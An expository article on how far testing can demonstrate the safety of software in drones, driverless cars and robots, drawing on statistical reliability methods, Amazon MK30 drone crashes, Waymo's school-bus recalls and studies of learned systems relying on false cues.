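Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as proving that a single program's failures are. Butler and Finelli concluded that regulators must either accept a less demanding target or give up on showing by experiment that it has been met.

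Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long a system is likely to keep running after a failure-free test. If an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours without failure after *T* failure-free hours is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A drone that has flown 360 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of flying another 360 and a 9% chance of flying another 3,600. An assessor who starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable can expect more. But in their example, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must start out practically believing that the system will run that long.

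A good development method only weakly supports such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all five previous projects, and the assessor had no earlier view of it, the same kind of calculation gives it a 6 in 7 chance of succeeding in the next. This calculation also assumes that the new project is comparable to the old ones.

Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars 400 years. A commercial service could cover these distances sooner with more cars, but only after it had begun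 carrying passengers.

Less severe events are easier to measure because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million clean miles would be enough to assess injury or crash rates. The FAA's broad definition of drone failure offers a similar advantage. A clean 360-hour test supports a limit of one failure in 120 hours. If only one failure in 1,000 seriously injures someone, the same test supports a limit of one serious injury in 120,000 hours. But the tests don't measure the share of failures that cause serious injuries, and a hidden weakness could make one in 1,000 much too optimistic. For example, a drone that fails mainly while descending between buildings will fail mainly when people are nearby, so its failures could be more likely to injure someone.

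How much testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence, so the infeasibility arguments do not set a single limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who credited them with one. Faster computers have made long simulated tests feasible, although assessors must then trust the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini also disagreed with people who cited their work to defend approving software without a probabilistic argument. They wanted assessments to state clearly when the evidence justifies only limited confidence. Regulators could then set a less strict requirement for a system's early years and treat it openly as a decision about acceptable risk.

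### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Assessors usually know something about a drone before it flies. Bayesian inference lets them include this knowledge by starting with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody has evidence for so much detail. When the tests produce no failures, the assessors' conclusion can depend heavily on the parts of the prior that they chose without evidence.

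Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for cases where the assessor can't justify a full prior distribution. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the RAND problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. In the least favourable case, a good car only just meets the stricter goal and a bad one is only just worse than human drivers, which makes the two as hard to distinguish as possible. The odds that the car is good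 start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. After *n* miles without a death, they have grown by a factor of about *e*^(*n*(*p* − *ε*)), where *p* is the human death rate per mile and *ε* is a hundredth of it. Therefore

*n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − *ε*) ≈ 69 million miles

This distance is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. But if the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the distance rises to 476 million miles.

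Suppose an assessor applies the same formula to a drone, starting with 90% confidence that it is 100 times better than its target. After 360 hours without a failure, the assessor could claim with 95% confidence that the drone fails less than once in about 480 hours, compared with once in 120 hours under the rule of three. But if the target is one failure in a million hours, the drone would need about 750,000 hours without a failure to reach the same 95% confidence. A 360-hour test would raise the assessor's confidence that the drone meets that target from 90% to only 90.003%, so nearly all of that confidence would come from the prior.

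The method therefore depends on a well-supported prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a separate safety subsystem that is simple enough to verify and doesn't rely on machine learning. The assessor would count how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. This is sensible, but there may be few such systems. Verification also wouldn't justify 90% confidence in a drone flying over a street full of overhead cables if the subsystem's requirements omitted cables.

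A single failure greatly increases the testing required. If one death occurs, the conservative method needs 3.9 billion miles, even with the 90% prior, to support a death rate a little under 40% of the human rate. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion miles.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much of a test record still counts after a software update or a move to another city. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million failure-free miles in the first city.

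| Confidence that the car is no less safe in the new city | Further clean miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor had 90% confidence that the car met a very strict goal in the first city, but has only a comparison to rely on in the second. The same figures apply if the software changes instead of the city. A 1% doubt about an update therefore requires further testing equal to more than a quarter of the original amount.

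Even conservative methods can give optimistic results if assessors misuse them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that the worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another. They derived the worst-case chance that software will handle a given number of future tasks without failing. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a drone fails on fewer than one flight in a billion, and the drone then completes 1,080 flights without failure. By their formula, the chance that it completes another 1,080 without failure is at least 97%. For the next million flights, the guaranteed chance is only about 90%, the same as the assessor's confidence before the test.

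Their 2026 paper deals with records that leave out what kind of failure occurred. A safety monitor in a car can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the record distinguishes the two. But suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the assessor knows which kind of failure it was, and has evidence that even good monitors occasionally fail in both ways, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence. This is roughly 1,000 times the number an assessor would calculate from a record that didn't specify the kind of failure.

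If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors almost never make that kind of mistake, no number of correct decisions is enough. The assessor has seen the mistake, and so has to take seriously the possibility that this monitor is not a good one.

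## Amazon's MK30 drone before and after its approval

In 2024 Amazon replaced the MK27-2 with the MK30, a six-propeller drone that takes off vertically and cruises on wings at up to 73 mph (117 km/h). The FAA says it weighs up to 83 pounds (38 kg) when carrying a five-pound parcel. Enough information about its tests and crashes is public to examine, for each crash, which condition the tests lacked and whether a stricter limit on the failure rate would have exposed the problem.

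### Testing before approval

Amazon says the MK30 logged more than 6,300 flights and 1,070 hours before its approval. It flew first on a tether, then in a cage, and finally outdoors at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, where the FAA monitored the flights. Testing ended with 360 hours of what Amazon calls FAA certification flights. The FAA approved customer deliveries in October 2024, and Amazon began them the next month in College Station, Texas, and Tolleson, Arizona, near Phoenix. The MK30 makes these deliveries under an FAA exemption.

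Amazon does not say whether all 360 hours were free of failures. If they were, the rule of three gives the same limit as before, one failure in 120 hours. Amazon's test flights lasted about ten minutes on average, so this is roughly one failure in 700 flights.

Amazon also wanted the drone to fly in light rain, so engineers ran its motors under water and sprayed the drone from several angles. These tests were probably a better check of whether wet parts keep working than of whether the sensors can measure height through falling drops.

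In early September 2024, two MK30s collided at Pendleton during tests of how the drone handles a motor failure. Drone News Africa's *Amazon suspends delivery trials after drones crash* (2025) describes an apparent operator error. The first drone lost a motor as planned and headed for an alternate landing pad. Operators then mistakenly launched a second drone, which also lost a motor as planned and headed for the same pad. One pilot was monitoring both drones. They locked wings about 130 feet up and fell.

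Amazon changed its procedures and training afterwards, but no amount of testing one drone at a time could have produced this collision. In service, two drones might need the same pad even if nobody makes a mistake, for example if a storm forces both to divert.

### The shutdowns of 16 December 2024

Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December, an MK30 dropped a parcel at a dummy house at Pendleton and flew back to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut power to all six propellers and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, gives this chain of causes:

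1. A software update made the drone's lidar, a sensor that measures height by bouncing laser pulses off the ground, more prone to errors in rain.
2. In light rain, the lidar gave a false height.
3. The software registered a landing.
4. The software stopped the propellers, as it should after a real landing.

The rain is the least certain part of this account. Bloomberg attributes this detail to documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates aviation accidents. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause in NTSB case WPR25LA063, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. The update,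 the false altitude reading and the shutdown are therefore well supported, but something other than rain may have triggered the false reading.

Whatever the trigger was, this was a common-cause failure, since both drones had the update. Amazon had said the MK30 had no single point of failure that could cause loss of control. The drone also has a separate computer that monitors the main flight control program and can switch to a backup controller. It is unclear whether this monitor used the same false height and so shared the flaw.

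A dispute followed over Amazon's decision to leave the MK27's two squat switches off the MK30. These are metal prongs under the drone that the ground pushes in on landing. The MK27 also had a lidar, and one person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that its software confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Three people familiar with the crashes said that the switches might have prevented them. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It also said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models.

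The critics' claim is plausible because, under the two-out-of-three rule, a false lidar reading could not have registered a landing while both switches were still extended. Amazon is right that this does not make the older design safer overall, and its drones crashed at least four times in 2022, three of them after sudden losses of power. But according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025), Amazon has since added "multiple sensor inputs" to prevent similar errors. One wrong sensor should therefore no longer be enough to stop the motors, which restores the kind of protection the switches gave.

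It also matters whether the faulty update had reached the drones delivering to customers, because if it hadn't, testing had partly worked by catching the fault before release. FLYING reported that Amazon was testing the update at Pendleton. Amazon told GeekWire that it continued to deliver safely to customers until 17 January 2025, a month after the crashes. These accounts suggest, but don't establish, that the customer fleet was running different software.

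A stricter limit on the failure rate at approval would probably not have helped. The NTSB called the update recent, so the certification flights probably used a different version of the software from the one that failed.

### How an update voids earlier evidence

Suppose a drone has completed 2,120 ten-minute certification flights, or about 360 hours, without failure. The manufacturer then installs an update that makes the drone shut down on half of its flights in light rain. If one flight in 50 meets light rain, the new failure rate is one in 100 flights.

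The manufacturer checks the update with 100 flights in ordinary weather. There is a 37% chance that none of them fails. If none does and the manufacturer adds these flights to the old record, it has 2,220 clean flights and a 95% upper limit of one failure in 740 flights, less than a seventh of the true failure rate. If it counts only the flights made with the new software, the limit is one in 33, which is correct but too weak to support an approval.

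An update to height sensing should not affect the battery or the wings, so the old flights could still count as evidence about those parts if the manufacturer showed that it had not. This is hard to show because a change to one part of a drone can affect another, as happened at Pendleton, where a change to how the drone measured its height led to its motors being switched off.

Testing the changed function directly takes much less testing than repeating the whole programme. In the example, five flights in light rain would have a 97% chance of revealing the fault, while it would take about 345 flights in ordinary weather to have the same chance. But the testers would have to suspect rain, and they might not if the drone had passed its rain tests before the update.

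### Dust and the second round of tests

When Amazon suspended deliveries on 17 January 2025, it said that the December crashes were not the "primary reason". It later explained that the drones had encountered more dust in Arizona than in Texas, and that dust could make their altitude readings inaccurate in "extremely rare cases". According to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, Amazon said the drones never had a safety event in flight.

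Drones with this weakness did enter service with customers, but the company found the problem before anyone reported an accident. The earlier tests apparently did not include enough desert dust to reveal it. More hours of testing in cleaner air would probably not have helped, but a short test campaign in Arizona might have.

On 21 February, during the pause, an MK30 crashed at Pendleton in a test designed to combine two hazards. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), testers put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but it hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate, and crashed. Amazon reported no mechanical failure, and the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the drone's failure to stay clear of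 an obstacle.

Descending was a sensible response to the aircraft above, but not with a cart below. A drone could pass a separate test for each hazard and still fail when both occur together. Random flying would rarely put a second drone overhead and an obstacle underneath at once, so the testers learned more by staging this situation than they could have from many more hours of ordinary flying. The unplanned ascent is also worrying because somebody might approach a drone that appears to have landed.

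Amazon says it tested its changes over more than 5,000 flights and 908 hours. Testers placed children's toys in landing spots, flew an airplane and a helicopter at the drone, and simulated failures of its motors, propellers and main flight computer at different points in a delivery. They also used construction cranes to test how well the drone avoided obstacles. The FAA approved the updates on 12 March, and deliveries resumed around the start of April.

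If all 908 hours were free of failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in 300 hours. If they included one failure, such as the February crash, the limit would be about one in 190 hours. It is unclear which flights Amazon counted, or whether they all used the final version of the software.

### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, about nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports, an unofficial archive of the agency's records, gives these times:

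| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers put up the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |
| About midday | The day's second scan is due |

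The weather was calm and clear. The crane reached about 197 feet above the ground, and the planned route was at about 200 feet. According to NTSB Reports, the second drone dropped about 145 feet in its last four seconds of data. It was flying east and its last recorded position was east of the crane, so this drop probably happened after the impact. Both drones were substantially damaged, and a battery caught fire. Gizmodo reports that one person was examined for smoke inhalation.

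A crane that goes up just after the ground crew's morning scan can stand for about five hours before the next scan. During that time, safety depends on the drone detecting the crane or on someone telling the operator about it.

Amazon's description of the MK30 suggests that the purpose of its obstacle sensing varied by phase of flight. During the descent to a delivery, it was meant to detect objects that might be missing from satellite images, such as trampolines and clotheslines. In cruise, the cameras helped the drone avoid other aircraft. Amazon did not mention avoiding fixed obstacles in cruise, so the drone may have relied on planned routes and rooftop scans to do that. At top speed, the drone covers about 107 feet a second. If its cameras first detected a thin boom from 300 feet away, it would have less than three seconds to turn.

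Amazon had used cranes in tests only months earlier, so it already knew they were a hazard. Those tests may have used a different height, speed or angle of approach, or the drone may have passed them by a narrow margin. A regulator would learn little from a report that testing "included cranes" without these details.

A stricter failure rate would have exposed the problem only if the test flights had included cranes that were missing from the route plan.

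The second collision would have been easier to prevent. Data from the first drone stopped at 09:49:03, more than seven minutes before the second left on almost the same route. A rule that halted departures whenever contact with a drone ended unexpectedly would have kept the second one on the ground, but an aircraft's failure rate doesn't measure whether its operator has such a rule.

Amazon resumed deliveries near Phoenix two days after the collisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association cited the collisions in its comments on Part 108 as evidence of a "systemic problem".

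### Cables and an apartment building

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing after a backyard delivery. Amazon had begun deliveries in the city earlier that month. The collision damaged the propellers and triggered what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, which brings the drone down quickly when something unexpected happens (Fox Business, *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*). Amazon itself reported the collision and paid for the repair.

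The landing limited the harm, but it would still have counted as a failure under the FAA's criteria for the MK27-2 because it was an emergency landing outside a recovery area. The NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, so a failure rate compiled from NTSB investigations would omit it.

A year and two days later, on 20 November 2026, an MK30 again struck a cable. It had just delivered shampoo to a house in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, and hit a fibre-optic line as it climbed away. According to a resident cited in *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026), the cable knocked off a propeller. This time the drone crashed onto a neighbour's garage and got tangled in power lines.

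Both drones hit a cable while climbing after a delivery, the same phase of flight in which the February 2025 test crash began. Amazon's description of the sensing mentions obstacles only during the descent. The tests may not have included thin cables above a drone climbing out of a backyard, or the drone may have detected such cables only some of the time. In either case, Amazon could cheaply test the drone with a cable strung over a mock backyard.

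After Waco, both Amazon and the FAA knew that the MK30 could hit an overhead cable. If the investigation finds the same cause in Michigan, the important question will be what either of them did about the hazard in the intervening year.

An MK30 also hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in early February 2026. A witness quoted in AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) said the drone moved slowly toward the building before pieces fell off it. The crash resembles the earlier example of a drone losing its navigation signal and flying into a wall, but the witness account isn't enough to tell whether navigation was at fault, and without a known cause, nobody can say which condition was missing from the tests.

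The investigations have reached different stages:

| Crash | State of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Pendleton, December 2024 | NTSB has given a probable cause |
| Pendleton, February 2025 | NTSB has given a probable cause |
| Tolleson, October 2025 | NTSB record has the facts but no probable cause |
| Waco, November 2025 | FAA opened an investigation; NTSB declined |
| Richardson, February 2026 | FAA opened an investigation |
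| Huntington Woods, November 2026 | FAA is investigating; accounts of the NTSB's role differ |

The NTSB told Gil that it was gathering information on the last of these and had not decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* says both agencies are investigating. The two crashes with a probable cause both happened at the test range.

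### Crashes per flight

Amazon told Gil that it was making nearly 6,000 flights a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages so far in 2026. At that daily rate, it would have made almost two million flights since January, so the daily figure probably covers only the recently expanded service. There is no comparable count for 2025, so the crane and Waco collisions cannot be turned into a rate. In November 2025, FLYING noted that Amazon had not updated its delivery count since passing 100 deliveries in 2023.

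The two 2026 crashes that made the news, in Richardson and Huntington Woods, amount to roughly one per 100,000 to 450,000 flights, if "hundreds of thousands" of packages means 200,000 to 900,000 and each package took one flight. The true rate may be higher, because the news may have missed some crashes and would probably miss most precautionary landings.

Even the worse end of this range is far better than one failure in 700 flights, the rate that a failure-free certification record would support. A drone that crashes once in 100,000 flights has a 98% chance of completing 2,120 flights without a crash. Testers would need to make about 300,000 flights, or roughly 50,000 hours of flying, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The MK30 could therefore have met a much stricter crash-rate limit than its certification hours could demonstrate and still later have hit a cable.

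Amazon plans to deliver 500 million packages a year by the end of the decade. At the estimated average rate, that would mean about 1,100 to 5,000 crashes a year, assuming that the new places were no more difficult than the old ones. That assumption is doubtful, because in August 2026 the company announced plans to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, and its approval lets the drone fly beyond the pilot's sight from the first day in a new location. A town with more overhead cables than Tolleson would change the deployment profile from the MK30's first flight there.

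## How a good average hides dangerous behaviour in learned software

Amazon has published too little about its flights for anyone to calculate a precise crash rate for the MK30. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes much more, and its cars have driven enough miles to give a fairly precise injury rate. They crash much less often than human drivers, but they also drove past stopped school buses and kept doing so for months after Waymo's engineers had identified the behaviour.

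### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its published figures.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
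|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and, because crash rates vary a lot within a city, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

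Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The analysis is still limited because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, the mileage data cannot be adjusted for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo also says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even if a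 fleet had no deaths.

Waymo pools all its software releases to get these figures, so an average over several years can look excellent while the current release has a serious fault.

### Stopped school buses

In Texas, as in the rest of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the two together caused cars that had stopped for a school bus to wrongly calculate that they were blocking it and drive on while it was still loading.

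Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the stop arm. Engineers identified the cause in October and sent a fix to the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December, Waymo formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

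The fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so this was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Waymo's cars are involved in an injury crash about once per 1.5 million miles, so the citations were slightly more frequent than injury crashes. None of the citations appears in the table above, because it counts only crashes and the cars passed the buses without hitting anyone.

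Even collisions with children might barely have changed Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes. If its cars had injured someone in ten additional crashes beside school buses, the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. The overall failure rate is weighted by how often each situation occurs, and stopped school buses are a small share of what a car meets on the road, so even a high chance of failure there adds little to the total.

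The rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would measure this weakness, but the recall report doesn't give the number of encounters. Without that number, outsiders cannot check Waymo's statement, reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that the November fix made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

The statement could be true, since human drivers also pass school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that cameras on Austin's 519 school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But those passes are spread over thousands of drivers, and a district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. Waymo's violations came from software that all its cars shared,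 so ticketing one car did not affect how any of them drove until the company changed the software.

### What happened after the fix

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating for about eight hours on school days, around the times when children travel. Waymo refused, and had grounds to. Human drivers in Austin have about 2.7 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars, so a pause would lead to more injury crashes if people drove themselves instead. But the district asked only for a limited pause, and it couldn't weigh the two risks without knowing how often the cars made errors around school buses.

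In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed the test. It was too small to prove much. Even if each car had approached a bus once a minute for the whole four hours, 480 approaches without an error would show with 95% confidence only that the violation rate was below about one in 160 encounters. An empty car park also lacks the traffic that had caused the software to misjudge whether the car was in the way.

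The violations after the fix had at least one other cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, in which a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The recalled software had misjudged whether the car was blocking the bus, and the November fix corrected that feature. It would not necessarily have helped in January, when the difficulty was recognising the bus's signals.

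Waymo may have had several such problems from the start. Its engineers found the August fault while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed school buses, which suggests that the cars had already been passing some buses for other reasons.

The district counted 24 violations by mid-January and had issued 25 tickets by early March. This slowdown is some evidence of improvement, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Audacy reports that the NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

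The dates don't show that the fix did nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and about 36 school weeks passed between the fix and the opening of NHTSA's query. Even if weekly incidents had fallen by two thirds, most would still have come after the fix. However, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March. If the incidents also stopped then, most of them must have happened within about 14 school weeks after the fix, and the weekly number could have fallen by at most about a third in that period. The fall per mile would be larger if the fleet was growing.

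NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't settle this. The agency's query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause. School Bus Fleet reported that the NTSB's detailed report would take one to two years from January 2026.

Two later recalls concern other specific conditions. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. The other recall covers cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so this second weakness could not have affected the average.

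While it worked on new software, Waymo tightened its weather limits for flooding and restricted freeway driving because of construction zones, according to NHTSA. Such restrictions are a sensible way to protect people quickly, because the cars meet dangerous conditions less often even before engineers improve how they handle them. But the weakness is still there, and it becomes dangerous again if the company lifts the restrictions too early.

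### Conditions missing from the training data

Waymo described the school-bus fault as two functions working badly together and did not attribute it to a lack of training data. This kind of fault can happen in any software. In learned components, a good average can hide a dangerous weakness in other ways too.

A learned component starts with arbitrary numerical settings, which training adjusts step by step to reduce the component's average error over a large set of examples. Each condition affects that average in proportion to its share of the examples. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows low sun on wet ground. A vision system that is wrong about every such image has an average error only 0.01 percentage points higher than one that is always right about them, so training has little effect on how the system handles them. If no image shows the condition, training does not constrain how the system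 responds to it, and the system may still answer with high confidence.

A drone with learned components therefore has a training profile as well as a test profile and a deployment profile. The training and test profiles are often nearly identical, because developers commonly collect one large data set and hold back part of it for testing. A condition missing from the training data will then be missing from the test data too. A tester of hand-written software may think of overhead cables that the programmer forgot, but testing on held-back data will not expose the same omission in a learned component.

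*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in robots meant for many tasks. Developers mostly collect and share recordings of experts succeeding at a task. A robot trained on these recordings has seen many cups picked up and few dropped, so it has learned little about what to do when something goes wrong. Sinha and colleagues argue that the range of the data matters more than its volume, and that it should include failures and rare or dangerous events. They acknowledge that collecting such examples may itself endanger people, which partly explains why there are so few.

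### Relying on the wrong cue

A system can also fail in conditions that its training data included, if it learned to rely on something that merely accompanied the right answer.

Suppose a delivery drone has to recognise people below before it descends. Its developers train it on aerial photographs in which 98% of the people are standing in sunshine. From above, a person is a small and variable shape, but a person's shadow is long and distinctive. A network that relies only on shadows will find 98% of the people in the training photographs. It will also find about 98% in test photographs from the same collection, but it will find nobody on an overcast day.

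Another 100,000 sunny photographs would not help, because the shadow would reliably indicate a person in all of them. The developers need photographs in which relying on the shadow gives the wrong answer, such as people without shadows and person-shaped shadows without people. If half the photographs were taken under cloud, the shadow network would find only about half of the people, and training would favour some other method.

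That other method might be recognising the human body, or it might be relying on a second accidental cue. If most of the cloudy photographs showed people on pavements, for instance, the network could learn to look for small dark shapes on grey surfaces. The drone would then find people in any weather but miss them on grass.

Failures of this kind give little warning. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses "silent failure" for a machine that acts confidently on a wrong picture of the world. The paper is mainly a literature review, and Or runs a company in this field, but one example is useful. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop. Its outdated map shows a clear aisle, but a pallet blocks part of its view, so it can be sure of only the next 0.8 metres. The planner proposes a sensible route and the controller accepts a valid speed. Neither reports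 an error, so an engineer who counted only error messages would record the trip as successful unless the robot hit something.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Even careful developers who use varied data may not know which method their system has learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) examines this problem. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many systems that score equally well in the developer's tests but behave differently elsewhere.

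D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers used during training. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged about 76% accuracy and typically varied by a tenth of a percentage point. On blocky versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to about 20%, and the typical variation between copies rose to more than two points. The researchers also found that networks that screen eye photographs for diabetic damage scored similarly on familiar images but differed more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

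These networks are old, and many newer ones handle altered pictures better, but the same reasoning applies to them. If several methods fit the training data equally well, an ordinary test score cannot show which one is in use, and the network may have learned its method by chance.

This makes software updates harder to assess. A drone's retrained vision system may score exactly as well as the old version yet have lost the ability to see a cable against a bright sky, if no test picture shows that scene. A regulator would learn more if the manufacturer trained the system several times with different random numbers and reported how much the results varied in each important condition. Wide variation in one condition would be a warning that the training data had not determined how the system behaves there. Consistent results would be less informative, since all the copies could rely on the same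 false cue.

### Experiments on robot arms

Researchers can study these problems more directly in simulation, where they can change one thing about a scene and keep everything else the same. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They use it to test vision-language-action models, learned systems that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The standard test uses tasks the model has practised, with objects close to their usual positions. By 2025, leading models completed more than 90% of these tasks.

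Two teams then altered the test. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues varied the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, and the amount of noise in the image. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues changed the objects, their initial positions, the instructions and the surroundings.

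| Experiment | Standard test | Altered test |
|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Plus* | About 95% | Below 30% for modest changes of camera viewpoint or starting position |
| *LIBERO-PRO* | Over 90% | As low as 0% |

The figures for altered conditions are the worst results, and other changes reduced performance much less. For example, a new background or different lighting hardly affected some of the better models in *LIBERO-Plus*.

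Rewording the instruction also had a fairly small effect, but this doesn't show that the models understood language well, because Fei and colleagues found that they tended to ignore the instruction completely. In the standard test, a model can often recognise the task from the scene, so it can succeed without reading the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* produced similar evidence. Models still made the grasping movement when Zhou and colleagues replaced the target object with an irrelevant one, and their behaviour did not change when the instruction was replaced with nonsense.

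This reliance on a false cue matters for safety. A robot that ignores its instructions will pass any test in which the scene makes the instruction unnecessary. If a person then tells it to leave the knife and bring the cup, it may bring the knife. The result also means that a small drop in performance when an input changes is not always a good sign, because the system may be ignoring that input.

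The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages should not be applied to newer ones.

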